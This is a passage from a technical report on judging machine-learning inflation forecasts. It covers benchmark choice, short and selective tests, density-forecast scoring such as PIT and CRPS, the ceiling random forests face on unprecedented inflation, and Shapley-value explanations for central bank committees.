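| Croatia | Before and after March 2020 | 3, 6 and 9 months | Seasonal ARIMA | Boosted trees better at 6 and 9 months before; ARIMA best at all three after |
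| Romania and region | Four quarters of 2023; three months of 2025 | Up to 4 quarters or 3 months | Naive forecast | RMSE ratios as low as 0.69, for a neural network |
| India | 24 quarters to early 2023 | One quarter and longer | Random walk | Tree models more accurate than linear models and neural networks |
| Indonesia | September 2020–December 2021 | Up to 16 months | ARIMA | RMSE ratio of 0.47 for boosted trees |

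The lowest of these ratios come from comparisons with weak benchmarks or from very short tests, so the ratios alone do not show that machine learning can halve forecast errors.

### Horizon and benchmark

Gains over a random walk tend to grow with the horizon, and the reason may have nothing to do with machine learning. Suppose monthly readings of year-on-year inflation follow an autoregression with one lag and coefficient φ, so that inflation gradually returns to its average. If σ² is the variance of inflation, the mean squared errors at horizon h are

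random walk: 2σ²(1 − φʰ)

autoregression: σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)

Dividing the second by the first and taking the square root gives an RMSE ratio of √[(1 + φʰ)/2]. With φ at 0.9, the ratios are:

| Horizon, months | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression's RMSE ratio to a random walk | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

An equation with one predictor achieves a 20% gain in point accuracy over a random walk at twelve months just by forecasting that inflation will return to its average. A complex model with the same gain may have learned nothing beyond this return to the average.

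The Dutch benchmark has a similar weakness at long horizons. It takes the latest monthly price change, adds a constant, and repeats the result for every month of the forecast. If prices rose 0.2 points more last month than their underlying pace, the twelve-month forecast will be 2.4 points too high. Berben and colleagues chose this benchmark because it had the lowest RMSE in 23 of 48 combinations of horizon and inflation measure, more than any other simple model. In the other 25, another simple model was more accurate, so the gain over the best simple forecast was smaller than reported.

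Readers can convert a ratio from one benchmark to another if they know both benchmarks' errors:

ratio to B = ratio to A × (RMSE of A / RMSE of B)

In the ECB's backtest for core inflation six months ahead, the forest's ratio is 0.80 against a random walk, 0.86 against an autoregression, and 0.95 against both the small BVAR and the staff projection. Three-quarters of the 20% gain over the random walk is therefore due to the weakness of that benchmark.

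The gain can disappear when the models are compared with an official forecast. Berben and colleagues compared their models with the short-term projections that the Dutch central bank makes every February, May, August and November. Over the full period, no model beat the official forecast of headline, core or services inflation by a meaningful and statistically significant margin. For headline inflation one and two months ahead, the official forecast was often significantly better. The models had these results even though they used revised data, which should have helped them.

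The official forecast accounts for announced changes in sales and energy taxes and includes some manual adjustments by staff. A fairer test would give the algorithms the tax announcements too, but a bank choosing between the two forecasts as they stand should expect the official one to be more accurate.

A model may be more accurate than the official forecast even if the improvement is not statistically significant. Four forecasts a year from 2010 to 2023 give a sample of at most 56. With that sample and the same error variances as in the Diebold-Mariano example, an RMSE reduction of less than about 7% would not be significant even at the 10% level that the Dutch study used.

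The exception was non-energy industrial goods, such as clothing and furniture. Before the pandemic, three versions of ridge regression were at least as accurate as the official forecast at every horizon. But so was the random walk with drift, which beat the official forecast at five months. The official forecast was weak for these goods, so a new model had the most room to improve on it here. One ridge version's advantage grew when goods prices surged, because it used helpful information from producer prices and other consumer prices.

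### Calm and turbulent periods

Large shocks increase the differences in accuracy between models. In the Dutch study, the interquartile range of the models' RMSE ratios was on average 3.3 times as wide over the full period as before the pandemic. A bank that tests only on calm years will therefore find it hard to tell good models from bad ones. Including 2021–2023 produces large differences, but they come mostly from one episode.

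The evidence is mixed on whether machine learning does better in turbulent times. The UK price-quote forecast was better only after 2020. Berben and colleagues cite a study of India by Das and Das (2024), in which a random forest was substantially more accurate than an ARIMA model only when the test period included the pandemic. The Indian result in the table is therefore harder to generalise, because its 24 quarters also include the pandemic. In the United States, however, the random forest got worse after 2020.

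The Croatian results even reverse depending on the measure of inflation. For monthly inflation at horizons of six and nine months, boosted trees were more accurate than the seasonal ARIMA before March 2020 and less accurate afterwards. For average annual inflation, the ARIMA was more accurate in the earlier, calm period and the trees were more accurate in the later, turbulent one. The annual comparison is particularly uncertain because there are only a few annual outcomes after 2020.

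### Headline, core and price components

Over the full Dutch sample, the models clearly improved on the random walk for core and services inflation but not for headline inflation, which peaked at 17.1% in September 2022. Before the pandemic, several models beat the random walk for headline inflation, but the gains for the other measures were smaller.

Some simple arithmetic explains why progress on core inflation may hardly show up in the headline rate. Suppose energy makes up 10% of the price index and has a forecast RMSE of 8 points, while the other 90% has an RMSE of 0.4 points. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the headline RMSE is

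√[(0.1 × 8)² + (0.9 × 0.4)²] = 0.88

Halving the error for everything except energy lowers the headline error by only 7%, to 0.82. To improve its headline forecasts in a volatile period, a bank has to forecast energy prices better, but the Dutch dataset had few long monthly series on energy or food prices.

One solution is to forecast each component separately and add up the results, as euro area central banks do for the near term. Oancea and colleagues cite a 2020 ECB study by Chalmovianský and colleagues that compared this approach with forecasting the total directly. One month ahead, the component approach's RMSE was 0.53 times that of the direct forecast for Italy and 0.38 times for the Netherlands. At twelve months, the ratios for the five largest euro economies were between 0.94 and 1.01, so the advantage had nearly disappeared.

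The Dutch central bank uses seasonal ARIMA models for more than 200 components of inflation in its official forecast. The machine-learning models did much worse than this forecast one and two months ahead, possibly because they forecast total inflation directly, while the much simpler ARIMA models used more detailed data.

Boaretto and Medeiros (2023), in *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning*, applied machine learning to the components of Brazilian inflation. Their random forest's error was at best 0.69 times that of an autoregression, but two linear methods came close, with a version of the lasso reaching 0.72 and a factor model 0.74. At the Bank of England, Joseph, Potjagailo and colleagues instead used price series for individual items to predict total UK inflation, in *Forecasting UK inflation bottom up* (2024). Ridge regression, also a linear method, was among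 their most accurate.

### Richer data or non-linearity

A random forest with hundreds of predictors uses more data than an autoregression and can also fit curves and thresholds. If it forecasts better, the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. This matters because a bank that needs only the extra data can use a linear model, which is easier to explain and maintain.

The Dutch study gives strong evidence that the gain in accuracy comes from the data. Ridge regression was the best method overall, and the best linear models either matched the non-linear ones or were significantly more accurate. Tree models were less consistent across horizons and measures. Adding common factors or preselecting about 30 predictors made little difference.

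How the researchers constructed the forecast mattered much more. They first had each model forecast year-on-year inflation directly. They also tried the path-average method, in which each model forecast the price change in each coming month and the researchers then added up the changes. Ridge regression was the worst machine-learning method with direct forecasts and the best with the path-average method. One likely reason is that the path-average method uses the monthly changes that are already known exactly, while a direct model has to estimate their effect.

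Evidence for non-linearity comes mainly from studies with few predictors. Kohlscheen (2022), in *What does machine learning say about the drivers of inflation?*, used a small set of theory-based variables for a panel of advanced economies. A random forest lowered the RMSE by 10% to 14% relative to simple linear methods at horizons of 6 to 12 months. In India, Pratap and colleagues also found that trees beat linear regression and the lasso when all used Phillips-curve variables. They attribute the neural networks' weaker results to the short sample of 93 quarters.

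These findings are compatible. A tree can capture thresholds that a linear model misses when there are only a few predictors, but with hundreds of predictors the linear model may pick up much of the same information from other series that move when the economy crosses a threshold. This is only a plausible explanation, since the studies also differ in country, period and benchmark.

A cleaner comparison gives both kinds of model the same information. *Correct Comparison of Predictive Features of Machine Learning Models* (Semiturkin and Shevelev, 2023) does this for inflation in Siberian regions. A bank can do it with four models, by fitting a linear and a non-linear model with few predictors and then with many. Suppose the benchmark is the linear model with few predictors. If adding predictors lowers the RMSE ratio to 0.90, and switching to a forest as well lowers it only to 0.89, nearly all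 the gain came from the added predictors.

### Short tests

Several of the large gains in the table come from tests that are too short to support them. Oancea and colleagues tested their Romanian models on four quarters. If two models are equally good and their errors are independent over time, there is a one-in-eight chance that one of them will be more accurate in all four. For the three months they used in the other countries, the chance is one in four. Testing nine countries adds less evidence than nine independent tests would, because the countries were all tested on the same three months and faced many of the same shocks.

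Their models also forecast the price index rather than inflation. If the naive forecast leaves the index unchanged, it assumes zero inflation, and almost any model will beat it when prices are rising quickly. The autoregressive distributed lag model, a linear regression on past prices and other indicators, is a better benchmark. It remained competitive when a sentiment index was the main predictor.

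The Indonesian study shows how much the result can depend on when the test period begins. Badrawani had 84 months of data and used the last 16 for the main test, in which every machine-learning model beat the ARIMA benchmark, with errors 45% smaller on average. He then repeated the comparison with test periods of 6, 9, 12 and 24 months. In the 12-month test, the ARIMA models were more accurate than every machine-learning model except boosted trees. In the 24-month test, the errors of both tree methods rose substantially.

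### Selective reporting

Researchers can try many models, periods and benchmarks, and then emphasise the combination that worked best. They may do this without intending to mislead anyone, since it is natural to write about the best result. How much this exaggerates the published gains in inflation forecasting is unknown, but a simple calculation shows that the effect could be large.

If a researcher in the example with 80 forecasts tests 20 models that are all exactly as accurate as the benchmark, and their results are independent, the best will have an RMSE ratio of about 0.94 on average. This gain is larger than the 5% improvement in the example, and it is entirely due to luck. Real models' results are correlated, which reduces the effect, but researchers often try more than 20 models.

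In the Dutch study, Berben and colleagues compared 61 models with their main benchmark over 12 horizons and four inflation measures, a total of 2,928 comparisons. If every model had been as accurate as the benchmark, about 290 comparisons would still have been significant at the 10% level by chance. The researchers limit the risk of mistaking such results for real gains by reporting results for all the models and adding tests that cover several models or horizons at once. In one of these tests, ridge regression's advantage for industrial goods before the pandemic held up across all ten horizons together.

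Choosing the best model and testing it on the same years is harder to defend. In the Croatian comparison, the seasonal ARIMA and a boosted-tree model both forecast annual inflation more accurately than the European Commission. But the researchers had picked these two from ten models for their low errors over largely the same years. The Commission had to publish its forecasts without knowing which method would turn out best.

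Choices about data preparation can matter as much as the choice of model. After 2020, adding price quotes to the UK combination lowered its error by 2.9%, with a p-value of 0.001. Chen and colleagues also report what happens when they prepare the quotes differently:

| Change to the price data | Loss of accuracy in the combination after 2020, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 29 statistics per category instead of 11 | 2.8 |
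| Leaving out sale prices | 2.6 |
| Replacing sale prices with estimated regular prices | 2.1 |
| Ignoring spending weights | 0.9 |

Any one of the first three changes would remove most of the gain from the price quotes. All four alternatives are reasonable, and a bank starting in 2019 could easily have chosen one of them. The p-value of 0.001 does not account for this, because it is calculated as if the chosen version were the only option.

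## Judging forecasts of the whole range of outcomes

An RMSE ratio compares only the accuracy of point forecasts, but a rate-setting committee also needs to know how far inflation could differ from the forecast. Suppose two models have the same RMSE and both forecast 2% inflation a year from now, but one gives a 3% probability of inflation above 4% and the other gives 20%. The committee might wait in the first case and raise rates as a precaution in the second.

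Since the 1990s, the Bank of England has published fan charts, which show probability bands around its inflation forecast. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) point out that the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Swiss National Bank give less explicit probabilities, and that few studies have checked whether density forecasts for their economies are reliable.

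### Calibration and sharpness

A density forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. Over many forecasts, inflation should exceed the stated 90th percentile 10% of the time. A forecast is sharper when its range is narrower. A model that always gives the spread of inflation over the past fifty years may be well calibrated, but the committee learns nothing from it about this year in particular. Forecasters therefore aim for the narrowest range that is still calibrated.

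The usual check on calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to inflation at or below the actual outcome:

z = F(y)

If a model gives an 80% probability to inflation of 2.6% or lower, and inflation turns out to be 2.6%, the probability integral transform (PIT) is 0.8. The PITs of a calibrated model spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a histogram of them is flat. The table shows how typical faults in a normal forecast distribution affect the PITs.

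| Forecast | PITs below 0.1 | PITs from 0.4 to 0.6 | PITs above 0.9 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Half as wide as it should be | 26% | 10% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump in the middle |
| Too low by one standard deviation | 1% | 12% | 39% | Rises to the right |

A histogram can look flat even when the forecasts are bad, because opposite faults can cancel out. Grob and colleagues found this in a factor model's one-month forecasts of US inflation from 1986 to 2025. The ranges were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, but the histogram for the whole period looked roughly flat. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the PITs and an even spread, gave a p-value of 0.97.

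Grob and colleagues therefore also used a running statistic that starts at 1. Each month they multiplied it by the density of the new PIT under a curve fitted to earlier PITs, so it grows if the forecasts keep making the same mistake. For calibrated one-month forecasts, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The factor model's statistic reached about 10,000 in the 1990s.

BVARs did worse, with ranges that were too narrow in most regions and at most horizons. Evidence of this accumulated in 2008–2009 for the United States and in 2021–2022 for the euro area. The full-sample test did not detect a problem with the one-month BVAR forecasts in either region. Grob and colleagues conclude that simple models often gave the most trustworthy ranges, but their detailed results include exceptions. A simple autoregression for changes in inflation was clearly miscalibrated for the United States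 at one month and for the euro area at twelve months.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures calibration and sharpness together. It compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Suppose a model gives equal probability to inflation of 1%, 2% and 3%, and inflation turns out to be 2.5%.

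| Range of x, % | F(x) | Step | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.111 | 1.0 | 0.111 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.222 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Total | | | | | 0.389 |

The CRPS is 0.39. An equivalent formula is easier to compute from simulated forecasts. It takes the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two forecasts drawn at random:

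CRPS = average |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average |xᵢ − xⱼ| = 0.833 − 0.444 = 0.389

If a forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. In this example, a single-number forecast of 2% would have scored 0.5, so the model's forecast did better by covering a range of outcomes. If inflation had been exactly 2%, the single-number forecast would have scored 0 and the model's forecast 0.22.

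The CRPS is measured in percentage points and has no upper limit. The Insee version of the forest study by Lenza and colleagues wrongly describes a forecast with a score of 1 as wholly inaccurate. A score of 1 would be very poor for a forecast one month ahead in a calm year, but quite good for one a year ahead in 2022.

### Scores for the tails

A committee worried about high inflation may care more about the 90th percentile than about the middle of the distribution. The quantile score judges one percentile at a time. For a forecast q of the percentile τ, it is

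QS = (y − q) × [τ − 1(y < q)]

For a 90th-percentile forecast q, the penalty is 0.9 for each point that inflation ends up above q and 0.1 for each point below. Raising q slightly therefore reduces the penalty by 0.9 per point of increase when inflation ends up higher, and adds 0.1 per point when it ends up lower. These effects balance when inflation exceeds q 10% of the time, so the true 90th percentile gets the best average score.

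The CRPS is twice the average quantile score over all percentiles. Weighting the percentiles by τ² before averaging emphasizes high inflation, and weighting by (1 − τ)² emphasizes low inflation. A bank can also weight the CRPS integral by the level of inflation, for example by counting only the part above 4%.

Comparing models only on the months when inflation was high, instead of using weights, rewards models that always predict high inflation. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose inflation is 2% in nine years out of ten and 6% in the other, and nobody can tell in advance which years will be high. One model gives these probabilities every year, and another predicts 6% every year with certainty. If only the 6% years are counted, the second model scores better, even though it is wrong in nine years out of ten.

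| CRPS | Each calm year | Surge year | Ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Alarmist | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3.60 |

Scoring only the surge year would favour the alarmist. The weighted score covers all ten years but counts only the part of the integral above 4%, so it concentrates on high inflation while still penalising false alarms. It averages 0.18 for the honest forecaster and 1.80 for the alarmist.

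### The ECB forest's density forecasts

Lenza and colleagues scored the ECB's quantile regression forest against the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters and an equally weighted combination of 500 BVARs. Survey respondents assign probabilities to preset ranges of inflation. To put all the forecasts in the same form, the researchers fitted a skew-t distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side and have fat tails, to the percentiles of each. The scores cover 2002 to 2022.

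| CRPS, percentage points | Forest | 500 BVARs | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, 3 months | 0.29 | 0.28 | |
| Headline, 6 months | 0.50 | 0.49 | |
| Headline, 9 months | 0.74 | 0.67 | |
| Headline, 12 months | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Core, 3 months | 0.14 | 0.14 | |
| Core, 6 months | 0.23 | 0.24 | |
| Core, 9 months | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Core, 12 months | 0.37 | 0.39 | |

For headline inflation, the forest's score is 10% worse than the BVARs' at nine months and 6% worse at twelve. For core inflation, it is 3% to 5% better from six months on. As with the point forecasts, the paper reports no significance test, and gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 points are weak evidence for either method.

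The forest did much better against the survey in forecasts of average headline inflation for the current year.

| CRPS, by quarter of the forecast | Forest | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The large fourth-quarter gap has little to do with forecasting skill. By then the forest has data up to September, so most of the year's average is already fixed. The forest also benefited from revised data. The survey's ranges are half a percentage point wide, which limits how sharp its forecasts can be. Even if every respondent knew for certain which range inflation would fall in, spreading the probability evenly over that range would give an average CRPS of about 0.08, the same as the forest's. Respondents also disagree, and pooling their answers widens the distribution further.

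Tests did not reject correct calibration for any of the three headline forecasts. Both models were less well calibrated for core inflation. The test rejected correct calibration for the BVARs at every horizon beyond three months, because their core forecasts were too high in the decade before the pandemic. The survey's core forecasts start only in 2017, too late for a useful test.

This test is easy to pass because the researchers used 1% critical values. With 80 independent forecasts, the share of outcomes below any percentile could differ from its stated value by about 18 percentage points before the test would reject. Up to a third of outcomes could therefore fall below the forest's 16th percentile without a rejection. The overlap between forecasts makes the test even weaker.

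Lenza and colleagues also averaged the six-month scores over rolling three-year windows. For headline inflation, the BVARs did better around the financial crisis because their forecasts reacted less to the slump and picked up the trough earlier. The forest then did better in the low-inflation years, and both models forecast the surge at the end of the sample poorly. For core inflation, the forest did better most of the time. Lenza and colleagues suggest that energy and food prices follow commodity prices roughly linearly, which favours the BVARs for headline inflation when commodity prices swing widely.

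Grob and colleagues found the opposite pattern across horizons with a distributional random forest, which chooses its splits to separate months with different distributions of inflation, not just different averages. For US headline inflation at one month, its ranges were too wide and its CRPS was 0.296, worse than the simple autoregression's 0.191. At twelve months its CRPS was 0.620, better than the autoregression's 1.005 and the BVARs' roughly 1.10.

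A 38% improvement at twelve months would be among the largest gains in this field, so it needs a careful check. Grob and colleagues attribute it to the longer history of inflation that the forest received. The forest's score worsened by only 8% between six and twelve months, while the autoregression's worsened by 53%. A score that worsens so little with the horizon can also mean that the model trained on outcomes not yet known at the forecast date, and a bank should rule this out before using the model.

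### Quantile regression and Macro-at-Risk

Economists can also produce a range of outcomes without machine learning. Quantile regression fits a separate linear equation for each percentile:

qτ = x′βτ

Quantile regression estimates the coefficients βτ by minimising the sum of the quantile scores in past data. The same predictor can have different effects on different parts of the distribution. A one-point fall in unemployment might raise the median forecast by 0.1 points and the 90th percentile by 0.3, so the range stretches upwards when the labour market is tight. However, estimates of extreme percentiles are unstable in short samples, and estimating each percentile's equation separately can produce a 90th percentile below the 75th.

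*Macro-at-Risk in the euro area*, an ECB occasional paper by Chahad, Mogliani and colleagues, presents a system of this kind for growth and inflation. It starts with about 350 quarterly indicators in nine groups, including financial conditions, money and credit, the labour market and commodity prices. For the variables in the staff projections, it uses the data vintages available at each date. The test covers 2013 to the third quarter of 2022, with horizons of one, four and eight quarters.

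The system has three steps:

1. Test equations with up to three indicators from one group, then equations with up to five indicators from different groups.
2. Fit a skew-t distribution to the estimated percentiles and re-centre it on the staff projection.
3. Combine the best equations, with weights proportional to 1/CRPS.

Re-centring moves the peak of the distribution, its most likely value, to the staff's number. Among the skew-t distributions with this peak and the original skewness, the researchers pick the one closest to the model's distribution P, which minimises

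Σᵢ P(xᵢ) × log[P(xᵢ)/ST(xᵢ)]

The combined forecast therefore takes its centre from the staff projection and the shape of the risks around it from the model. One quarter ahead, re-centring lowered the CRPS of the best equations by a median of about 5% and the 90th-percentile score by about 10%. Eight quarters ahead, it made little difference, probably because the staff projections had large errors in 2022. A bank could re-centre a forest's distribution in the same way.

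Variety mattered more than the number of indicators, as equations with two indicators from different groups usually beat those with up to three from the same group. Labour market indicators were particularly informative about the risk of high inflation when used alone, but much less so in combinations, perhaps because price and cost indicators carried the same information. All the best combinations for forecasting the overall distribution of headline inflation four and eight quarters ahead included a measure of uncertainty.

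Many of these findings depend on the period. The advantage of labour market indicators came mainly from the recent surge, and they were no better than others before the pandemic. The household saving ratio signalled high inflation very well in 2021–2022, after lockdowns had left households with unusual savings, but it lost its predictive power when Chahad and colleagues excluded those years. Energy prices added little even during the surge, in part because the models had no information about the coming war in Ukraine. The researchers therefore recommend regularly reassessing the choice of equations, but this has limits, since a reassessment in 2019 would have given no reason to select the saving ratio.

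Chahad and colleagues combined eight equations into a final distribution for headline inflation. From the third quarter of 2020, it pointed to higher inflation in 2021 than the staff projected, and from March 2021 it did the same for 2022. Between 2017 and 2022, it predicted the direction of the staff's error 60% to 75% of the time.

This record is partly due to selection. The researchers kept only equations that had predicted the direction correctly at least 80% of the time in the second half of the sample, a rule nobody could have applied in 2020. They acknowledge that the results would have been much weaker without it. Random guessing would also have about a one-in-five chance of getting the direction right at least 60% of the time over 23 independent projection rounds.

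The distribution around the December 2022 projections is a better test, because its outcomes came after the selection period. Both headline and core inflation stayed inside the 68% band through early 2024. However, the paper's introduction describes the risk to headline inflation as upside, while its results section describes a downside risk that later materialised.

### Outcomes beyond the training data

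Quantile regression can forecast inflation rates that have never occurred before, because its fitted lines extend beyond the data. A forest only averages past outcomes, so its forecasts cannot exceed the highest of them. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) illustrates this with Iowa corn yields, where a forest could not forecast a record harvest even when the trend pointed to one. In practice, the point forecast stays below the highest past outcome, because each leaf of the ECB's trees contains at least ten observations.

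Euro area inflation in December 2021 was 5.0%, the highest twelve-month rate in the ECB forest's data up to then. A forest trained on those data could not assign any probability to inflation above about 5% a year later. Its highest possible forecast was therefore roughly no change, which is what a random walk would have forecast. Actual inflation in December 2022 was 9.2%, but any staff projection above 5% would have been above the forest's entire band and so would have looked too high.

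At shorter horizons the ceiling matters less, because the ECB's forest forecasts only the price growth still to come. Suppose prices have already risen 7% over nine months, and the fastest three-month growth in the training data was 8% at an annual rate. The forest can then forecast year-on-year inflation of up to 7 + 8/4 = 9% three months ahead, even if inflation has never been that high.

One way modellers can respond is to let the forest extrapolate. A local linear forest uses the forest's weights to fit a straight line through similar past observations, then extends that line beyond the data. In simulations with test data far outside the training range, *Progression* (2024) found that an ordinary forest performed worst in every scenario. But the data were artificial, and a line fitted to a few calm years may point in the wrong direction during a surge.

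Another remedy is a residual correction, in which the forest predicts the errors of a first model. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* proposes this with a linear regression as the first model. If a bank uses a BVAR instead, the ceiling applies only to the forest's correction, and the BVAR's part of the forecast has no such limit. The bank can also train the forest on changes in inflation instead of its level. If inflation is 5% and the largest past rise over a year was 3 points, the ceiling on the year-ahead forecast becomes 8%.

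The skew-t distribution that Lenza and colleagues fitted for their scores also extends above the highest past outcome. The forest has no data there, so the skew-t formula determines the shape of that part of the tail. The published CRPS values therefore measure the forest and the fitted curve together, and a bank that used the forest's raw percentiles could get different scores.

Raising the ceiling does not guarantee a better forecast. US data include inflation rates above 14%, yet random forests forecast US inflation poorly in 2020–2022, as Montes-Galdón notes. *Who Saw It Coming?* reports that nearly all kinds of models missed the 2021 US surge because decades of stable inflation dominated their training data. A forest has a similar problem if the latest indicators resemble those of calm years, because it then gives almost no weight to the months of high inflation.

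The paper's remedy is to give the 1970s more weight. A simple time-series model fitted to data from 1960 to 2020 forecast inflation of around 3.5% for 2021. Adding the errors that the same kind of model had made in 1978–1979 raised the forecast to 6.83%, and actual inflation was 6.93%. Some of this accuracy comes from hindsight, because the 1978–1979 episode was chosen partly for its resemblance to early 2021, which came after the forecast date. A version that uses oil price growth to set the weights relies less on such choices.

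A bank could apply the same idea to a forest by drawing months of high inflation more often when it grows the trees. The ECB forest's data begin in December 1991, so for the euro area the bank would first have to find such months. It could use data from individual countries with higher inflation, if it is willing to assume that prices there responded to shocks in the same way.

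## Explaining a forecast to policymakers

If a model gives an 82% probability that inflation will exceed the staff projection, members of a rate-setting committee will want to know why before they act. They may ask which data moved the forecast, why it differs from last quarter's, and what would happen if the bank raised rates or oil became more expensive. Staff can answer questions about the data and the revision with some extra computation, even for a forest of 500 trees. The software will also estimate the effect of higher rates, but that estimate is likely to be wrong.

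### Shapley values

If a model has a learned function inside an economic equation, forecasters can explain its forecast using the equation's named components. For other models, they usually use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a game. In forecasting, the predictors take the place of the players. A predictor's Shapley value is the average change in the forecast when it is added, across every order in which the predictors could be added.

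Suppose a model uses only wages and inflation expectations:

| Data used | Forecast, % |
|---|---|
| Neither (the average forecast) | 2.0 |
| Wages | 2.6 |
| Expectations | 2.3 |
| Both | 3.2 |

Wages raise the forecast by 0.6 points if added first and by 0.9 points (from 2.3% to 3.2%) if added after expectations, so their average contribution is 0.75 points. Expectations add 0.3 or 0.6 points, for an average of 0.45. The two contributions add up to 1.2 points, the gap between this forecast and the average one. Together, wages and expectations add 0.3 points more than the sum of the effects each has when added first, and the Shapley value splits this extra equally between them.

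With n predictors, the contribution of predictor k is

φₖ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and k) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other predictors, |S| is the number of predictors in the set, and f(S) is the forecast that uses only the predictors in S. The ECB's forest has 62 predictors, which can form about 4.6 billion billion sets. Lenza and colleagues therefore used Tree SHAP, software that shortens the calculation by exploiting the structure of the trees.

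Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, lists the properties that make Shapley values attractive. The contributions add up to the forecast, and two predictors get the same share if they have the same effect when added to any set of the others. A predictor's contribution to a weighted average of models is also the weighted average of its contributions to each model, which is convenient for a hybrid system. If wages contribute 0.4 points to a BVAR's forecast and 0.75 to a forest's, they contribute 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.5 points, to a weighted average of the two. The contributions to both models have to be calculated using the same reference period.

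In a residual correction, the two models' contributions add up to the final forecast. But if the correction model's only input is the BVAR's past residuals, staff can explain a 0.4-point correction only by saying that the BVAR's recent forecasts have been too low.

### The ECB's decompositions

The ECB adds up the contributions of individual predictors by group, since a committee can't usefully discuss 60 separate numbers. In *Background slides*, Lane (2025) charted the results for services and for non-energy industrial goods from January 2023 to January 2025. Both charts show inflation momentum, the annualised growth in prices from one three-month period to the next, and split its deviation from the mean into contributions from inflation expectations, wage growth, real activity, producer prices and other factors.

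Shapley values add up to a model's prediction, not to actual inflation. The charts appear to break down actual momentum but have no separate category for the forest's errors, so "other factors" probably includes them.

The group names can also be misleading. In the dataset that Lenza and colleagues describe, the inflation expectations group contains seven series. Four are European Commission surveys of firms and consumers, one is a German survey about future inflation, and two are US consumer price indices, which do not measure expectations.

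From 2019 to 2022, the forest's signal that inflation would rise over the next six months came mostly from the expectations group and from producer prices. The other groups, including commodity prices, contributed very little. But over the whole test from 2002 to 2022, the three-month Euribor, a short-term interest rate, had the largest average contribution of any single predictor. A ranking of predictors over twenty years may therefore be a poor guide to which ones drive today's forecast.

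Lenza and colleagues also plotted the contributions of four important predictors against the predictors' values. The contributions of unemployment, negotiated wages and the Euribor followed roughly straight lines, apart from a kink where interest rates reached their lower bound. The contribution of the fourth, a survey of how consumers expect prices to change over the next twelve months, rose steeply once the balance of answers passed a threshold, especially for core inflation.

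In *Selling price expectations for services*, Bobeica, Paredes and colleagues (2024) found a similar threshold after adding a survey of services firms to the forest. Before the surge, the survey ranked 13th on average among 60 variables for explaining services inflation three months ahead. By mid-2024 it ranked fifth. Firms report in the survey whether they will raise prices but not by how much, so Bobeica and colleagues suggest that it may indicate how often firms change them.

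These thresholds are weaker evidence of non-linearity than they look. Lenza and colleagues drew their plots from a model estimated on the full sample, including the surge. If all the readings above a threshold come from 2021 to 2023, a tree that splits there has only separated the surge from other years, and any series with record readings in those months would show a similar jump. Bobeica and colleagues expect the effect to fade as inflation returns to normal.

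### Why the forecast changed

Arce and colleagues report that wages and selling price expectations were the main drivers of revisions to the core inflation projections in 2025, though they do not say how much each contributed. The obvious way to calculate this is to subtract each predictor's old contribution from its new one. If wages contributed 0.50 points last quarter and 0.75 now, they account for 0.25 points of the revision.

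This works only if the model has not changed. Most banks would re-estimate a forest when new data arrive, which can move the forecast even if the latest indicators are the same as before. Staff can separate the two effects by running both versions of the model on both datasets, as in this invented example:

| Forecast, % | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Re-estimated model | 2.8 | 3.0 |

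The new data add 0.3 points to the forecast in the old model and 0.2 in the re-estimated one, an average of 0.25. Re-estimating the model adds 0.2 points with the old data and 0.1 with the new data, an average of 0.15. The two averages add up to the whole revision of 0.4 points.

Explaining a revision to a direct forecast takes one more step, because the bank uses a different model for each horizon. In June, it forecasts December inflation with its six-month model, and in September it uses its three-month model. The revision therefore reflects the switch between models as well as three months of new price data. Staff should show the two effects separately, or the committee may attribute the whole revision to wages or expectations.

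### Correlated predictors

As with the components of a Phillips curve, the data may not show how much each of two related predictors contributes to a forecast. Suppose two wage series are nearly identical and both are now one unit above their average. A linear model with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.3 makes the same forecast as one with 0.6 and 0. In the first model, each series contributes 0.3 points, while in the second, one series contributes all 0.6.

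Grouping related series solves this problem, since wages contribute 0.6 points in both models, but it does not help when the related series are in different groups. Lenza and colleagues suggest that commodity prices contributed little because other predictors, such as expectations, had captured their signal. A committee that saw only the chart might conclude that energy had little to do with the surge in inflation.

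Analysts can also calculate a group's contribution in two ways. They can add up the contributions of its individual series, as the ECB does, or treat the group as a single unit. Suppose two wage series and one expectations series add 0.3 points to the forecast only when all three are present. Each series then gets 0.1, so the first method gives wages 0.2. The second gives wages and expectations 0.15 each. A group with many series can therefore look more important under the first method.

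Another remedy is to use fewer predictors. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) cites work by Buckmann and Joseph as an example of selecting the relevant variables by hand. Fewer predictors make the explanation clearer but may make the forecast worse, since much of the gain in some studies came from using many.

### Filling in absent predictors

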